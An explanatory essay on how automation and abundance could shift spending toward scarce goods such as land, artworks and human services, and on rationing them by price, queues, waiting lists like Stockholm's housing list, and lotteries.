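If robots build and maintain the ten beach houses for free, the rent stays at £50,000 as long as households bid as they did before. But they might well bid more, because when food, clothes and travel also cost almost nothing, every household has more money left over, including those without a house on the bay.

Under some assumptions, scarce goods would absorb nearly all income. The outcome depends mostly on whether people ever get enough of the cheap goods.

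### What is left for scarce goods

*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) links the value of a good in fixed supply to total spending on machine-made goods. In its model, people own resources such as energy and their own working time. They can turn these into automated goods or use them directly, for example by heating a room or taking an afternoon off. They can also pay for sites, whose number never changes. Prices are in units of resources.

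Suppose a person gets β log s of satisfaction from s sites and γ log z from using z units of resources directly, where β and γ are weights. One more site adds about β/s, and one more unit of resources adds about γ/z. If a site costs p units of resources, the person does best when the last unit spent on sites adds as much satisfaction as the last unit used directly, so (β/s)/p = γ/z, or ps = (β/γ)z. If everyone has the same weights, summing over the population gives pS = (β/γ)Z, where S is the number of sites and Z is the total that people use directly.

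Paying for a site uses up no resources, because the payment only passes to the owner. So if the economy has M units of resources and makes X automated goods that take q units each, Z must equal M − qX. The total value of the sites is therefore

pS = (β/γ)(M − qX)

Song relied heavily on generative AI for the paper's derivations, but these few lines of algebra are enough to confirm this one.

Suppose there are 100 units of resources and ten sites, and β equals γ. If people spend 50 units on automated goods, the sites are worth 50 in total, or 5 each. If automation cuts that spending to 10, the sites are worth 90, or 9 each. But cheaper automated goods do not always reduce spending on them, because people may buy enough more to offset the lower price.

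| Automated goods bought | Price of each | Spent on them | Price of a site | Sites' share of all spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 5 | 33% |
| 50 | 0.2 | 10 | 9 | 47% |
| 250 | 0.2 | 50 | 5 | 33% |
| 400 | 0.2 | 80 | 2 | 17% |

*Total spending exceeds 100 units because the rent that one person pays is another person's income.*

In the second row, people buy as many automated goods as before and spend what they save on sites and direct use. In the third, they buy five times as many at a fifth of the price, and sites cost the same as they did at the start. In the last, people want so many more automated goods that sites become cheaper.

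Which row applies depends on how quickly people tire of automated goods. If everyone is alike and doubling the automated goods they have exactly halves the value of one more, the price of sites stays the same. If that value falls by more than half, sites become more expensive, and if it falls by less than half, they become cheaper.

Food is a good candidate for the second row, since people can eat only so much. Computing has behaved in both ways. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted in a June 2026 conversation with two economists that the number of transistors in the world had grown more than a trillionfold, yet the share of the economy spent on them had fallen for decades. But by then, Nvidia's H100 chip cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, because AI had created new uses for it.

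If people stop wanting more automated goods at some point even when they are free, spending on those goods falls to almost nothing as their cost does. This is the case in a post-scarcity economy, where most goods are abundant. In the example, the price of a site then rises towards a limit of 10. Sites never take more than half of all spending, because people keep using some resources directly. In general, the limit on their share is β/(β + γ), where β is the weight people put on sites and γ is the weight they put on direct use, so sites could take three-quarters of spending only if β were three times γ. Automation can therefore double the price of a site in this economy, but the price can't keep rising for ever unless the stock of resources grows too.

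This result rests on several simplifications, most of which Song lists. It assumes that everyone puts the same relative weight on sites and direct use, that there is only one kind of scarce good, that nobody cares about rank, and that companies compete until prices equal costs. If one company held the patent on the machines, it could keep prices high, and some of the money that households would have bid for sites would go to its shareholders instead.

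### How a mild preference can absorb almost all spending

In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell gives an example in which the scarce good's share has no such ceiling. Trammell asks whether wages could remain a large share of income once machines can do everything people do. Most economic models predict they could not, but he begins with a case in which they would, because people like having some things done by humans.

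Let K be the amount of machine-made goods that a person consumes and L the amount of human services. The person's satisfaction is

10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

As the supply of machine-made goods grows without limit, this person's satisfaction from them approaches 10. Human services can add at most 1, so the person could live very well without them.

In a market, prices are proportional to the value of one more unit, which here is 10e^−K for machine-made goods and e^−L for human services. The share of spending that goes to human services is therefore

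Le^−L / (Le^−L + 10Ke^−K)

Human services stay fixed at L = 1, because building more machines doesn't make more people. Their share of spending rises from about 9 per cent at K = 1 to 20 per cent at K = 3, 52 per cent at K = 5 and 99 per cent at K = 10. By then people have ten times as many machine-made items as at the start and will pay very little for one more.

L could equally stand for beach houses or Vermeers, and the formula would then describe a post-scarcity economy in which people spend nearly all their income on scarce goods.

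At K = 10, the scarce good takes 99 per cent of spending but provides only about 6 per cent of the person's satisfaction, so someone who couldn't afford any of it would lose that 6 per cent and keep the rest. Spending shares show which goods are hard to get, but they are a poor measure of how well people live.

Trammell's result differs from Song's because the two models contain different goods. Trammell's model has only two, and people can get enough of the machine-made one. In Song's model, people also use resources directly and never get enough of them, so some spending always goes to resources.

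### Why new goods might draw spending away

Trammell doubts that human labour would keep a large share of income in practice. Some of his reasons imply only that spending would shift from labour to other scarce goods, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts and clear flight paths for private jets. That shift would lower the incomes of workers such as singers, but not those of people who own the scarce goods. Mining alone accounts for 1.2 per cent of American output, while all wages in arts, entertainment and recreation account for less than 0.6 per cent.

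Other spending could go to what Trammell calls contest goods, such as weapons, lawyers, advertising and beauty products. Their value depends on how much of them a person or country has compared with rivals. Machines can make many of these goods without limit, so they are not positional goods in Hirsch's sense, but they may never become abundant. Opponents in a lawsuit, for example, can keep trying to outdo each other, as Anna and Ben did over suits.

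Spending on contest goods depends on how effort affects the chance of winning. In the simplest case, a side's chances depend on its share of the total effort. If everyone's supply doubles, the price then falls by at most half, so total spending on the contest does not fall. Legal spending could fall as a share of income if, beyond some point, the outcome of a case depends only on the evidence and more legal work makes no difference. Military spending could keep rising if the largest force nearly always wins.

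People might also never get enough of some things that machines could supply, such as extra years of life. Trammell gives charity as another example, since some philanthropists would always value helping one more person, or even creating one more happy artificial mind.

Time is a different kind of limit. An evening at a concert is an evening not spent on something else, so the cost of going rises as the alternatives improve. Trammell writes the satisfaction of someone who gives a fraction L of their time to human performances as

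(1 − L)N(1 − e^−K) + L

where N is the quality of machine-made entertainment. An extra moment with the human adds 1 and gives up N(1 − e^−K). If K is 1 and N is 2, the machine-made alternative is worth about 1.26, so this person gives human performers no time at all, even if the tickets are free.

The argument that limited time restrains demand is much stronger for services and events than for other positional goods. Everyone has to live somewhere, so a house on the bay takes no more of a family's time than a house inland, and a Vermeer takes up only a little wall space. Demand for a cellist's time is more constrained, even if she has a million admirers, because each of them has only 24 hours a day and an hour with her competes with everything else they could do.

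Trammell's strongest argument is that people may spend their extra income on products nobody has invented yet. A Mongolian economist in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend the rest of their income on singers. Mongolia is far richer today, but the share of income spent on singers is still close to zero because people found other things to buy, such as cars and smartphones.

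A small change to the formula shows the effect. Let satisfaction from machine-made goods be N(1 − e^(−K/N)), where N rises as inventors find more uses for the goods. With N and K both at 10, human services fixed at 1 take 9 per cent of spending, as before. If K rises tenfold, their share rises to 99 per cent if N stays the same, but falls to 1 per cent if N also rises tenfold.

Trammell compares human services to Coca-Cola, whose maker has controlled the supply of the original drink for more than a century. Americans now buy far more soda than they did in 1940. If there had been only one other soda, Coca-Cola's share of spending would eventually have risen as people had enough of the rival. Instead, companies invented hundreds of new drinks, and the original's share of American soda sales fell from over 50 per cent in 1940 to under 20 per cent. Trammell also uses the Mona Lisa, the most valuable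 painting in the world, to show that new products can reduce a scarce good's share of spending. The painting may be worth about $900 million, perhaps more than all its copies together, but that is less than *The Da Vinci Code* took in cinemas after adjusting for inflation. The film took about $760 million in 2006.

Neither comparison is conclusive for positional goods. A positional good has no close substitute in easier supply, whereas most people who want a cold sweet drink will accept another brand. The Mona Lisa is a better test, but it isn't for sale, and we could infer little about originals as a group from the price of one object. Inventors have found substitutes for scarcer things than soda, though. Higher crop yields, for example, have reduced the land each person needs.

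The desire for rank could also shift spending towards machines. In Trammell's view, rich people can stand out by owning a sports team, founding a rocket company or trying to be the richest, without buying rare things or hiring large staffs. People who seek rank in these ways save more, so they would own a growing share of wealth, and most of what they buy would be more machines.

In the conversation with Patel, Imas replied that tycoons have usually accumulated wealth to win other people's admiration and have then spent it, for instance on libraries. Trammell thought death was one of the main reasons fortunes have been spent, because they passed to heirs who squandered them and foundations that gave them away, and that longer lives might end this. Imas agreed that his prediction would fail if a few people wanted to accumulate wealth for its own sake and lived long enough.

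### Imas's case for human services

Imas expects spending to move towards what he calls the relational sector, meaning goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and craftwork as well as the arts. His opening example is Starbucks, which cut staff and automated its cafés, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas. But its chief executive also credited ceramic cups and better seats, which robots could provide, with keeping customers in the cafés.

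Part of the argument rests on Baumol's cost disease, named after the American economist William Baumol. Performing a Schubert string quartet takes as many players and minutes as it did in his lifetime. Factories have meanwhile become far more productive and can pay higher wages, so orchestras have to pay more too or lose their musicians. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to factory goods such as shirts, and take a larger share of spending if people keep attending them.

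Imas treats this as good news for workers, because spending shifts to the jobs that machines haven't taken. But musicians' pay rose because they could earn more in other jobs. If machines did all the other work, employers outside the relational sector would no longer compete for workers, and wages would depend on how many people wanted to sell their services and how many wanted to buy them.

The more important part of Imas's argument is that people buy different things as they become richer. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, tried to separate this income effect from the effect of changing prices. They studied employment in farming, manufacturing and services in 39 countries since the Second World War. As a country grows richer, its people spend a smaller share on food and a larger share on services, and this pattern did not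 fade at higher incomes. Household surveys from the United States and India gave similar estimates, despite the difference in living standards. In their model, income effects accounted for over 73 per cent of the predicted movement of workers between sectors within countries. An earlier study by Timo Boppart had found that income and prices mattered about equally.

These results support the idea that people do not simply buy more of everything. They are weaker evidence that people will want services provided by humans, because the services category also includes banking, telephone calls and other things that customers would happily buy from a machine. Until recently only people could provide most services, so we can't tell from past spending how much of the demand was for a human provider.

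Richer Americans spend a larger share of their money on goods and services that take a lot of labour to produce. Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, found this using data on all consumer spending. The extra demand should raise the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. But the labour share has fallen since about 1980 because equipment became cheaper and companies used it in place of workers.

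In a 2018 draft, Hubmer estimates that replacing workers with equipment lowered the labour share by 11.6 percentage points between 1950 and 2007. Rising incomes raised it by 7.7 points, and shoppers' switch to goods that had become cheaper lowered it by 1.1. Until 1982 the income effect was slightly larger than the replacement effect, at 4.2 points against 3.6. Equipment prices then fell faster, and replacement lowered the share by 8 points while higher incomes raised it by only 3.5.

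Both sides use these findings. Trammell emphasises that technology won. Imas answers that the labour share can shrink while the relational sector remains a large part of the economy, and that nearly 50 million Americans already work in education, care, hospitality and similar fields.

Imas also points to what the rich buy today. In 2022 the highest-earning fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much overall as the lowest-earning fifth, but the gap was wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Billionaires have handmade clothes and personal chefs though they could afford any machine-made product. Trammell doubts that this predicts what ordinary people will buy once they are as rich. Today's middle-class families are richer than wealthy medieval households in most ways, but they spend a smaller share of their income on performers because they prefer things that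 had not been invented then.

Imas thinks performers are a misleading example. A doctor's work includes filling in insurance forms and calling drug companies, and patients would not miss the human in those tasks. They may still want a person to tell them the diagnosis. The two disagree mainly about whether enough people would pay for that, and Imas says nobody has the data. Researchers could collect some by asking people what they would pay for the same service with and without a human in each task.

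Most relational services are not positional goods. Training another nurse does not make other nurses' care worse, and a country could have many more nurses if machines took over other jobs. The price of an hour of nursing might therefore stay moderate even if total spending on nursing grew. Only sought-after individuals, such as famous surgeons, would earn much scarcity rent.

### What land and house prices show

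The past two centuries are a partial test, because industry made most goods much cheaper while the supply of land in good locations grew slowly. *No Price Like Home* (Knoll, Schularick and Steger, 2017) compiles house prices for 14 rich countries from 1870 to 2012. After inflation, prices hardly rose until the middle of the twentieth century, then rose strongly. Land prices account for about 80 per cent of that increase, and building costs for the rest.

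The flat period is evidence against the view that cheap goods always drive up rents, since manufactured goods became far cheaper between 1870 and 1950. Knoll and colleagues point to railways and other new transport, which opened up land that had been too remote to use. In Song's terms, S grew, so the total value of sites could rise without each one becoming more expensive. After 1950, transport improved more slowly and many governments restricted building. A forecast for a post-scarcity economy therefore depends partly on whether better transport and cheap construction would again open up enough desirable land.

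Newer figures are mixed. American house prices had passed their 2006 peak by 2022 after adjusting for inflation, while Finnish prices were lower in 2024 than in 2012. House prices also rise when interest rates fall, because buyers can borrow more, so higher prices don't prove that land has become scarcer.

Household budgets partly avoid that problem. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the average American family spent about 57 per cent of its budget on food and clothing in 1901 and about 23 per cent on housing. By 2003 food and clothing took about 17 per cent and housing about 33 per cent. Some of the money freed by cheaper food and clothes therefore went to housing, but most went to other things, such as cars, health care and pensions. Housing still took about a third in 2022, although Americans were richer than in 2003. Trammell's case of 99 per cent looks remote on this evidence,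 but the budget figures can't rule it out, since Americans in 2022 were still far from having all the machine-made goods they wanted.

### Who owns the scarce goods

Rent is income for somebody, so how higher rents affect a household depends on what it owns. Suppose Anna and Ben have 50 units of resources each, Anna owns all ten sites, and they can rent sites by the week. Both put equal weight on sites and direct use, and each wants the same fixed amount of automated goods, which takes 25 units to produce.

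Ben has 25 units left and spends half of them on sites. At a price of 5, he can use 2.5 sites and Anna can use the other 7.5. If automation then cuts the cost of each person's goods to 5, Ben has 45 units left and spends 22.5 on sites, but the price rises to 9, so he still gets 2.5. He is better off because he can use 22.5 units of resources directly instead of 12.5, but his share of the sites stays the same however cheap the automated goods become.

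Song's formula for a person's share of the sites is

(1 − δ) × share of leftover resources + δ × share of site ownership

where δ is β/(β + γ), or one half in this example. Ben has half the leftover resources and no sites, which gives him a quarter. If machines did all the work and Anna owned the machines too, he would have no resources either. Anna or the government could give him exactly the same food, clothes and robot help as she has, and his share of the sites would still be zero.

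Under the formula, if Ben owns all the sites and Anna has all the leftover resources, each gets half the sites. If a government then divided ownership of the sites equally and changed nothing else, Anna's share would rise to three-quarters. Reformers who want equal access therefore need to know who owns everything else. In most countries, though, people who own a lot of one asset probably also own a lot of the others.

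In the United States, the richest tenth of households own nearly nine-tenths of company shares but less than half of housing by value. Housing is thus the main asset of ordinary families, but Patel and Trammell doubt that rising land values would protect them. An ordinary house is valuable mostly because it is near other people and their jobs, and it may not be useful for making AI systems or attractive to the very rich. If people no longer commuted, a plot in a commuter suburb might lose value while a plot on the bay gained. Imas further concluded that a tax on land values, which the nineteenth-century writer Henry George proposed, would not raise enough for the large payments that people without work might need.

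Trammell suggested that governments could instead levy a broad tax, buy company shares with the revenue and give the shares to everyone. Imas preferred shares to a regular government payment because people who depend on a cheque also depend on whoever is in power.

Even if 400 households had equal wealth and wanted equally to live in the bay, each could afford only about nine days a year in one of its ten houses. Any family that wanted to stay all year would have to give up nearly everything else it could buy, and 39 other households would lose their nine days.

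## Queues: paying with time instead of money

A government could end the bidding for the ten beach houses by making them free. It would then need some form of non-price rationing, which means deciding who gets a scarce good by any rule other than who pays most. The most familiar rule is first come, first served. Queuing can use up nearly all the value of whatever people are waiting for, though it seems free and looks fair because rich and poor have the same 24 hours in a day.

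### How long people will wait

In *A Theory of Rationing by Waiting* (1974), the economist Yoram Barzel treated waiting time as a price that people set by competing with one another. For example, 50 people might want ten free seats at a concert. The keenest would wait up to 50 hours for a seat, the next keenest 49, and so on down to one. They all value an hour equally, and each has a good idea of how keen the others are.

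If everyone came an hour before the doors opened, 50 people would compete for ten seats. Anyone who wants to be sure of a seat therefore comes earlier, and so do others who expect this. At a wait of 20 hours, 31 people are still willing to queue, so each still has a reason to arrive before the others. People stop coming earlier once the wait is a little over 40 hours, when the person whose limit is 40 stays at home, leaving ten people for the ten seats.

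Those ten value their seats at 41 to 50 hours each, or 455 hours in total. They have waited about 400 hours between them, so their combined gain is about 55 hours. The person who values a seat most gains about ten hours, and the one of the ten who values it least gains about one.

Clemson University's *Queuing Lines and Lists*, a set of lecture notes on Barzel's theory, gives the general rule. If P* is the market-clearing price and w is the value of an hour, the wait is

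t* = P* / w

Suppose 50 people want ten concert seats and each values an hour at £10. A seat that would sell for £400 then takes a 40-hour wait. Selling the ten seats would raise £4,000, enough to give all 50 people £80 each, but nobody receives the 400 hours spent queuing. Economists call this loss rent dissipation, because the effort people spend to get a good uses up its value. A lottery would do better here, since ten random winners would get seats worth 255 hours in total, on average, without waiting.

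The loss depends on how long the people who miss out would have waited. If nobody outside the top ten would wait more than five hours, the ten winners would lose only 50 of the 455 hours their seats are worth to them. Now suppose that 500 people want to go, that the keenest would still wait up to 50 hours, and that each of the others would wait six minutes less than the one before. The wait rises to 49 hours, which leaves the winners only 5.5 of the 495.5 hours their seats are worth. Overlapping tastes draw crowds to the same few places and so make the queues there more wasteful.

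Faster service would not shorten the wait. According to the Clemson notes, the wait depends on what the good is worth, not on how long it takes to serve each customer. If robots served people twice as fast, more people would stand in line at any moment, but each would wait as long as before.

The example also assumes that people judge the size of the crowd correctly. If five others wait 40 hours for the concert and go home without a seat, they lose another 200 hours, and the total time spent queuing is worth more than the seats.

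### Whose time is cheapest

Suppose that fifty people would each pay £40 for one of ten seats, but waiting costs the first person 10p an hour, the second 20p and so on, up to £5 for the fiftieth. The first would wait up to 400 hours. The eleventh, at £1.10 an hour, would give up after about 36. The ten people whose time costs least therefore each wait a little over 36 hours, which costs them £200 in all, half of what their seats are worth to them. If everyone's time cost the same, whether 10p or £5 an hour, the wait would use up the whole £400.

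Suen (1989) reached the same conclusion for more general cases in *Rationing and Rent Dissipation in the Presence of Heterogeneous Individuals*. Under certain conditions, the loss is smaller when the value of people's time varies more from person to person, and this variation matters more than the average value.

In reality people differ both in what they would pay and in what their time is worth, and the seats go to those who will wait longest. A student who would pay £30 and values time at £5 an hour will wait six hours. A surgeon who would pay £200 but values time at £50 an hour will wait only four, so the student gets the seat. Donald Nichols, Eugene Smolensky and Nicolaus Tideman applied this idea to public services in 1971. They argued that waiting works as a price that is lower for people on low wages, so a free clinic with long waits mostly attracts them, while people whose time is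 worth more pay to go elsewhere.

This result may appeal to people who think that money distorts who gets what. The surgeon can offer £200 because she has more money than the student, and perhaps not because she cares more about music. But there are less wasteful ways to help the poor. Sah's *Queues, Rations, and Market* (1987) compared four ways of distributing a scarce good. The poor did best with rations they could sell, followed by rations they couldn't sell, queues and the open market. The rich did best on the open market.

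Queues do not always favour the poor. The Clemson notes show that high earners fill them when demand responds more strongly to income than to price. Someone who earns twice as much as another person loses twice as much by waiting an hour, but if she would pay four times as much for the good, she will wait twice as long. A free beach house could well be such a good, since rich families will already pay far more than others to be by the sea.

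### What petrol queues cost

Economists could measure these losses at American petrol stations in the 1970s, when price controls kept petrol below its market price. Albrecht, Tabarrok and Whitmeyer (2026) put the national shortfall in February 1974 at roughly 9 per cent, but big cities ran short while other areas had plenty. Queues in the cities did not draw petrol from places with a surplus, as higher prices there would have.

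In 1979 and 1980, price controls differed from firm to firm, so stations in the same area charged different prices, according to *Market behavior under partial price controls*, a technical report on the petrol trade. The economists Robert Deacon and Jon Sonstelie used this as a natural experiment. In the spring of 1980, drivers could wait in line for cheap petrol or pay more elsewhere without waiting, as described in Plausibly Exogenous' *Value of Time* (2024). Suppose the cheap station saves a driver $1.50 on a tank and has a 15-minute queue. If she joins the queue, she values her time at $6 an hour or less, and if she drives on, at $6 or more.

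According to Wolff (2014), in *Value of time*, Deacon and Sonstelie (1985) used the choices of 170 drivers to estimate that drivers valued an hour at about 78 per cent of their gross wage. Wolff suspects that estimates of this kind are too high, because people who pay to avoid a queue may be avoiding the irritation as well as the lost time. Wolff's own estimate, about half the wage, is based on drivers on rural highways, who slowed down by about a quarter of a mile an hour for each dollar increase in the price of a gallon of fuel. In Barzel's theory, it makes no difference whether people lose pay by waiting or find it unpleasant. The difference would matter in an economy without jobs, where people would no longer lose pay by queuing but could still be bored.

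*The Welfare Costs of Rationing by Waiting* (Deacon and Sonstelie, 1989) estimated the total loss. Price controls transferred money from suppliers to drivers by making petrol cheaper, but drivers lost the equivalent of 116 per cent of this gain in competing for it. Time in the queue was only part of that loss. Drivers waited as long to buy five gallons as 15, so they bought more per visit. This made sense for each driver, but when everyone did it, it added costs such as storage without adding any petrol.

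This combined cost can exceed the discount. For example, a price cap might save drivers 10 cents a gallon but also lead refiners to supply less. If the last gallon is then worth 15 cents more than the capped price, drivers will spend up to 15 cents' worth of time and trouble to save 10 cents. The 116 per cent figure is an estimate that depends on the value of drivers' time, which Wolff's comparison shows to be uncertain.

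Queues for concert seats probably cause less of this extra waste, because nobody can stock up on seats. Drivers can stock up on petrol, so the fear of a shortage can cause one. Hofmann and Reinmuth (2025) studied a two-week panic in Britain in which drivers bought early because they expected stations to run out. They distinguish the burden of longer shopping trips from the harm done when petrol goes to people who need it less.

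### When nobody has to work

Few people in a post-scarcity economy would lose wages by queuing, but in Barzel's theory they would wait longer because their time would be worth less. Suppose the 50 concertgoers give up their jobs and an hour becomes worth half as much to each of them. Each is then willing to wait twice as long, and the winners wait 80 hours instead of 40. Since each hour is worth half as much, their total loss is the same as before. Heated pavements and free food would have the same effect, since people are willing to wait longer when waiting is more pleasant.

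The loss from queuing falls only if some people enjoy the wait. Tennis fans camp overnight in a London park for Wimbledon tickets, and some of them treat it as part of the holiday, so waiting is little or no burden to them. But if more than ten such people want ten concert seats, an ordinary wait won't put any of them off, and the seats will go to those with the most stamina.

Free time won't necessarily become less valuable, however. Someone who queues for an hour gives up whatever else they could have done with it. People without jobs have more free hours, which tends to make each one less valuable, but if Trammell's argument about entertainment is right, they will also have better things to do with them. So we can't tell from the theory whether people would wait for more hours than they do now.

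Suen's reasoning suggests that a more equal society could have more wasteful queues. Much of the present difference in what people lose by waiting comes from differences in their wages. If nobody earned a wage, an hour might be worth about the same to everybody, and the queue would then destroy more of the good's value. Differences in how much people enjoy their leisure would limit this effect.

People could also send robots to wait for them. If everyone can send one to the concert hall, all 50 people will send theirs early, because doing so takes none of their time. If the organiser still admits the earliest arrivals, robots will soon arrive weeks ahead, and then years ahead. The organiser can either require people to wait in person, which keeps the seats for those willing to spend the time, or let them put their names on a list and go home.

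### Stockholm's list

Stockholm has used a waiting list to allocate rental housing for decades. Swedish rules hold the rents of many central flats well below what people would pay for them. The city's housing agency, Bostadsförmedlingen, runs the list, which covers flats across the region. Anyone aged 18 or over with a Swedish identity number, or the coordination number given to some foreigners, can join, according to the agency's *About the Stockholm Rental Agency*. People then apply for particular flats, and priority goes to whoever has been registered longest among those who meet the landlord's conditions, such as income and household size.

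| Area | Average years on the list, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Inner city | 21.1 |
| Inner suburbs | 15.3 |
| Outer parts of the city | 10.5 |
| Other municipalities in Stockholm County | 6.1 |
| Whole region | 9.0 |

*Time that new tenants of ordinary rental flats had spent on the list, from Bostadsförmedlingen.*

Stockholm's housing agency describes queue years as a means of payment in its report on the 2025 rental market, and they do behave like one (Bostadsförmedlingen, 2025). Of the almost 21,000 homes it had to offer, just over 800 were ordinary flats in the inner city. One of these, on a square in the fashionable Södermalm district, went to someone who had been on the list for 41.4 years. That is about the longest wait possible, because people have only been able to collect queue time for a little over 40 years. Meanwhile, the agency returned 673 older flats, mostly in outlying areas, to their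 landlords because too few people wanted them, up from 39 in 2020.

The average wait was 5.8 years for a newly built flat and 9.6 years for an older one, largely because new flats have higher rents. Tenants who accept a higher rent can therefore usually get a flat sooner. Since 2023, the agency has let tenants move into hard-to-let flats without losing the queue time they have built up.

People on this list live elsewhere during the 21-year wait, instead of standing in a physical queue, and keep their place for a small annual fee. Nearly everyone who might ever want a flat therefore has reason to join. At the end of 2025 the list had 894,592 names, but 731,912 of them, or 82 per cent, had not applied for a single flat that year, so its length is a poor measure of how many people are looking for a home. The list is also easy to misread. The landlords' association Fastighetsägarna says that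 85 per cent of the city's residents are on it, but according to the agency only 42 per cent of those registered live in the city.

Economists have a separate theory for lists of this kind, which Cotton Lindsay and Bernard Feigenbaum published in 1984. The Clemson notes summarise it. A person joins if

V e^(−gt) > c

where V is what the good would be worth today, t is the expected wait, g is the rate at which the good loses value as the person waits, and c is the cost of joining. Suppose a flat would be worth £20,000 to somebody now, loses value at 10 per cent a year and costs £2,000 to join the list for. She joins if the wait is under about 23 years. In Stockholm c is tiny, so even a long wait puts few people off. What they lose is the use of the flat in the meantime. A flat that would have suited someone at 25 may not suit them at 46, when they have two children and a job in another town.

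A shorter wait for housing can lengthen the waiting list, because more people think it is worth joining. If 100 people a year get flats and each waits ten years, the list has 1,000 names. If builders double the supply and the wait falls to six years, the list has 1,200. The housing agency would be doing better even though its list had grown.

People who join a waiting list early do best, whatever their time is worth. Stockholm's housing agency writes to everybody in the county who is about to turn 18, and many join on their birthday. Someone who moves there at 40 starts from zero. Some landlords partly offset the advantage of long waits by reserving flats for young people, who would otherwise compete with applicants decades older. In a post-scarcity economy, longer lives would make it harder for newer applicants to compete. People who refuse every flat keep adding to their waiting time, so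 the time needed for the best flats could rise with the age of the oldest applicants.

### Selling a place

The list avoids most of the waste that Barzel described, so the new tenant of a central flat keeps much of the difference between its rent and what others would pay. That makes the contract worth buying. Fastighetsägarna's *Svart hyresmarknad*, a 2024 report on illegal letting, cites a 2006 estimate that half of all flat swaps in inner Stockholm concealed a sale. Buyers paid 5,000 to 6,000 kronor a square metre, or at least 250,000 kronor for a 50-square-metre flat. The police later linked four murders in 2014 to the trade.

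Selling a contract was already illegal, and since October 2019 buying one has been a crime too. Tenants must also have lived in a flat for a year before they can swap it, which makes a sale harder to disguise. The experts whom Fastighetsägarna interviewed think the trade has fallen, though a police specialist admitted this might only reflect poorer information. In the association's 2024 survey, 3 per cent of landlords, and 10 per cent of those in the largest cities, said they had discovered such a sale in the past year. Fastighetsägarna blames the rent rules and wants rents closer to what tenants would pay, which would benefit its members.

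People in an ordinary line seem much more reluctant to trade. In the field experiment in *A Market for Time* (2003), most people let a stranger cut in when offered up to $10, but few took the money.

### Rules for a better queue

Some queues cannot be replaced by waiting lists, because people need the service soon or have to be present. *Optimal Queue Design* (Che and Tercieux, 2023) examines how a manager should run such a queue. In its model, people arrive at random, and everyone gains the same amount from being served and loses the same amount for each minute of waiting. The manager can turn people away or remove them, decide the order of service, and choose what to tell them, but cannot force anybody to stay.

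Their answer is to cap the length of the queue, serve people in order of arrival and tell them nothing except whether to join or stay. Suppose a counter serves one person a minute while two arrive, and being served is worth a ten-minute wait. Without a cap, people keep joining until the queue is about ten minutes long and the last person gains nothing, because they ignore the delay they cause for others. With room for only three, the counter is just as busy, but nobody waits more than about three minutes. When arrivals are irregular, a very short queue sometimes runs out and leaves the counter idle, so the best cap takes that idle time into account.

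Serving people in order matters because they can leave the queue. Under this rule, a caller on hold moves steadily forward, so the longer she has waited, the less time she usually has left. If staff picked callers at random, a long wait would suggest that there were more callers than expected, and more people would hang up. Telling people less makes them more willing to wait, since somebody who knew there were 40 people ahead might leave. Che and Tercieux point out that call centres already work much like this. However, their goal is the best result on average, and a caller who stays only because nobody told her how many people were ahead may have grounds for complaint.

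The model fits a busy counter better than the ten-seat concert. Che and Tercieux assume that people arrive by chance, but concertgoers choose when to come. If the organiser lets only ten people queue, they race for those ten places, and the winners still arrive more than 40 hours early. A cap on the queue would be more useful for a small gallery that shows an original Vermeer all year round. Whoever comes when there is room gets in, and the others know at once to try another day.

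### Queuing with qualifications

People can spend years in education, as they spend hours queuing outside a concert hall, to get one of a limited number of places. Fred Hirsch compared the competition for attractive jobs to an obstacle course that gets longer as more people finish it. A ministry that once hired people with a school-leaving certificate might ask for a degree when there are 50 certificate holders for every 10 posts, and for a master's when degrees become common.

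Barzel's arithmetic applies to study requirements. Suppose the 50 candidates value a post at between one and 50 months of extra study, and the ten who study longest get in. The requirement rises to about 40 months, even if the work in the ministry has become no harder. The successful candidates together spend 400 months on extra study for posts that are worth 455 months to them.

Study usually teaches people something, unlike queueing. It may also help the ministry pick candidates who will do the job well, which would benefit the people who depend on them. Hirsch's comparison applies only to the part of a qualification that serves to get ahead of other candidates. But that part may waste more time than a queue does, because candidates often cannot tell how they compare until they have sat the exams, whereas fans who expect to miss the concert stay at home. Somebody who drops out after 30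 months, or finishes and finds that others have better grades, has spent that time without getting the post.

Today the wages that students give up partly limit the length of the course. In a post-scarcity economy they would give up little or no pay, and tuition could be free. More people could then afford to stay in education, and if the number of top posts did not grow, ministries would have more qualified candidates to choose from. Some candidates would enjoy the extra years of study, but those who wanted only the post would simply wait longer for it.

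A ministry could stop the course from lengthening by setting a fixed standard and drawing lots among everyone who met it, but it would sometimes turn away the best candidate in favour of one who was merely good enough.

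## Lotteries, quotas and points

If an organiser draws ten names from a hat, none of the 50 people who want seats has to queue. The seats are worth an average of 255 hours in total to the winners, whereas a queue leaves its winners with a total benefit of 55 hours after subtracting the time they spent waiting. The draw therefore produces more than four times as much benefit, but on average eight of the ten keenest fans miss the concert.

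A government can also hand out equal rations, or points that people spend on a limited set of goods. Nobody has to wait under these rules, but officials must know who is applying, often have to judge what each applicant needs, and usually have to stop people from selling what they get.

### When a queue still does better

If everyone's time is worth the same, each winner in a queue gains only the difference between the longest they would wait and the longest the keenest person who misses out would wait. That difference is large when a few people are far keener than everyone else. If 50 fans want ten tickets, and the ten keenest would wait 41 to 50 hours but the other 40 only five, a queue would leave its winners 405 hours better off in total, compared with 131 hours on average for a lottery.

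Taylor, Tsui and Zhu (2003), in *Lottery or waiting-line auction?*, concluded that, in general, the less people differ in how long they would wait, the better a lottery does compared with a queue. In their simulations, the lottery did better in most circumstances.

Koh, Yang and Zhu (2006), in *Lottery Rather than Waiting-Line Auction*, worked out how the answer depends on the spread of people's limits. If n people compete for m seats and their limits are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the gain from a queue divided by the gain from a lottery is

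(m + 1) / (n + 1)

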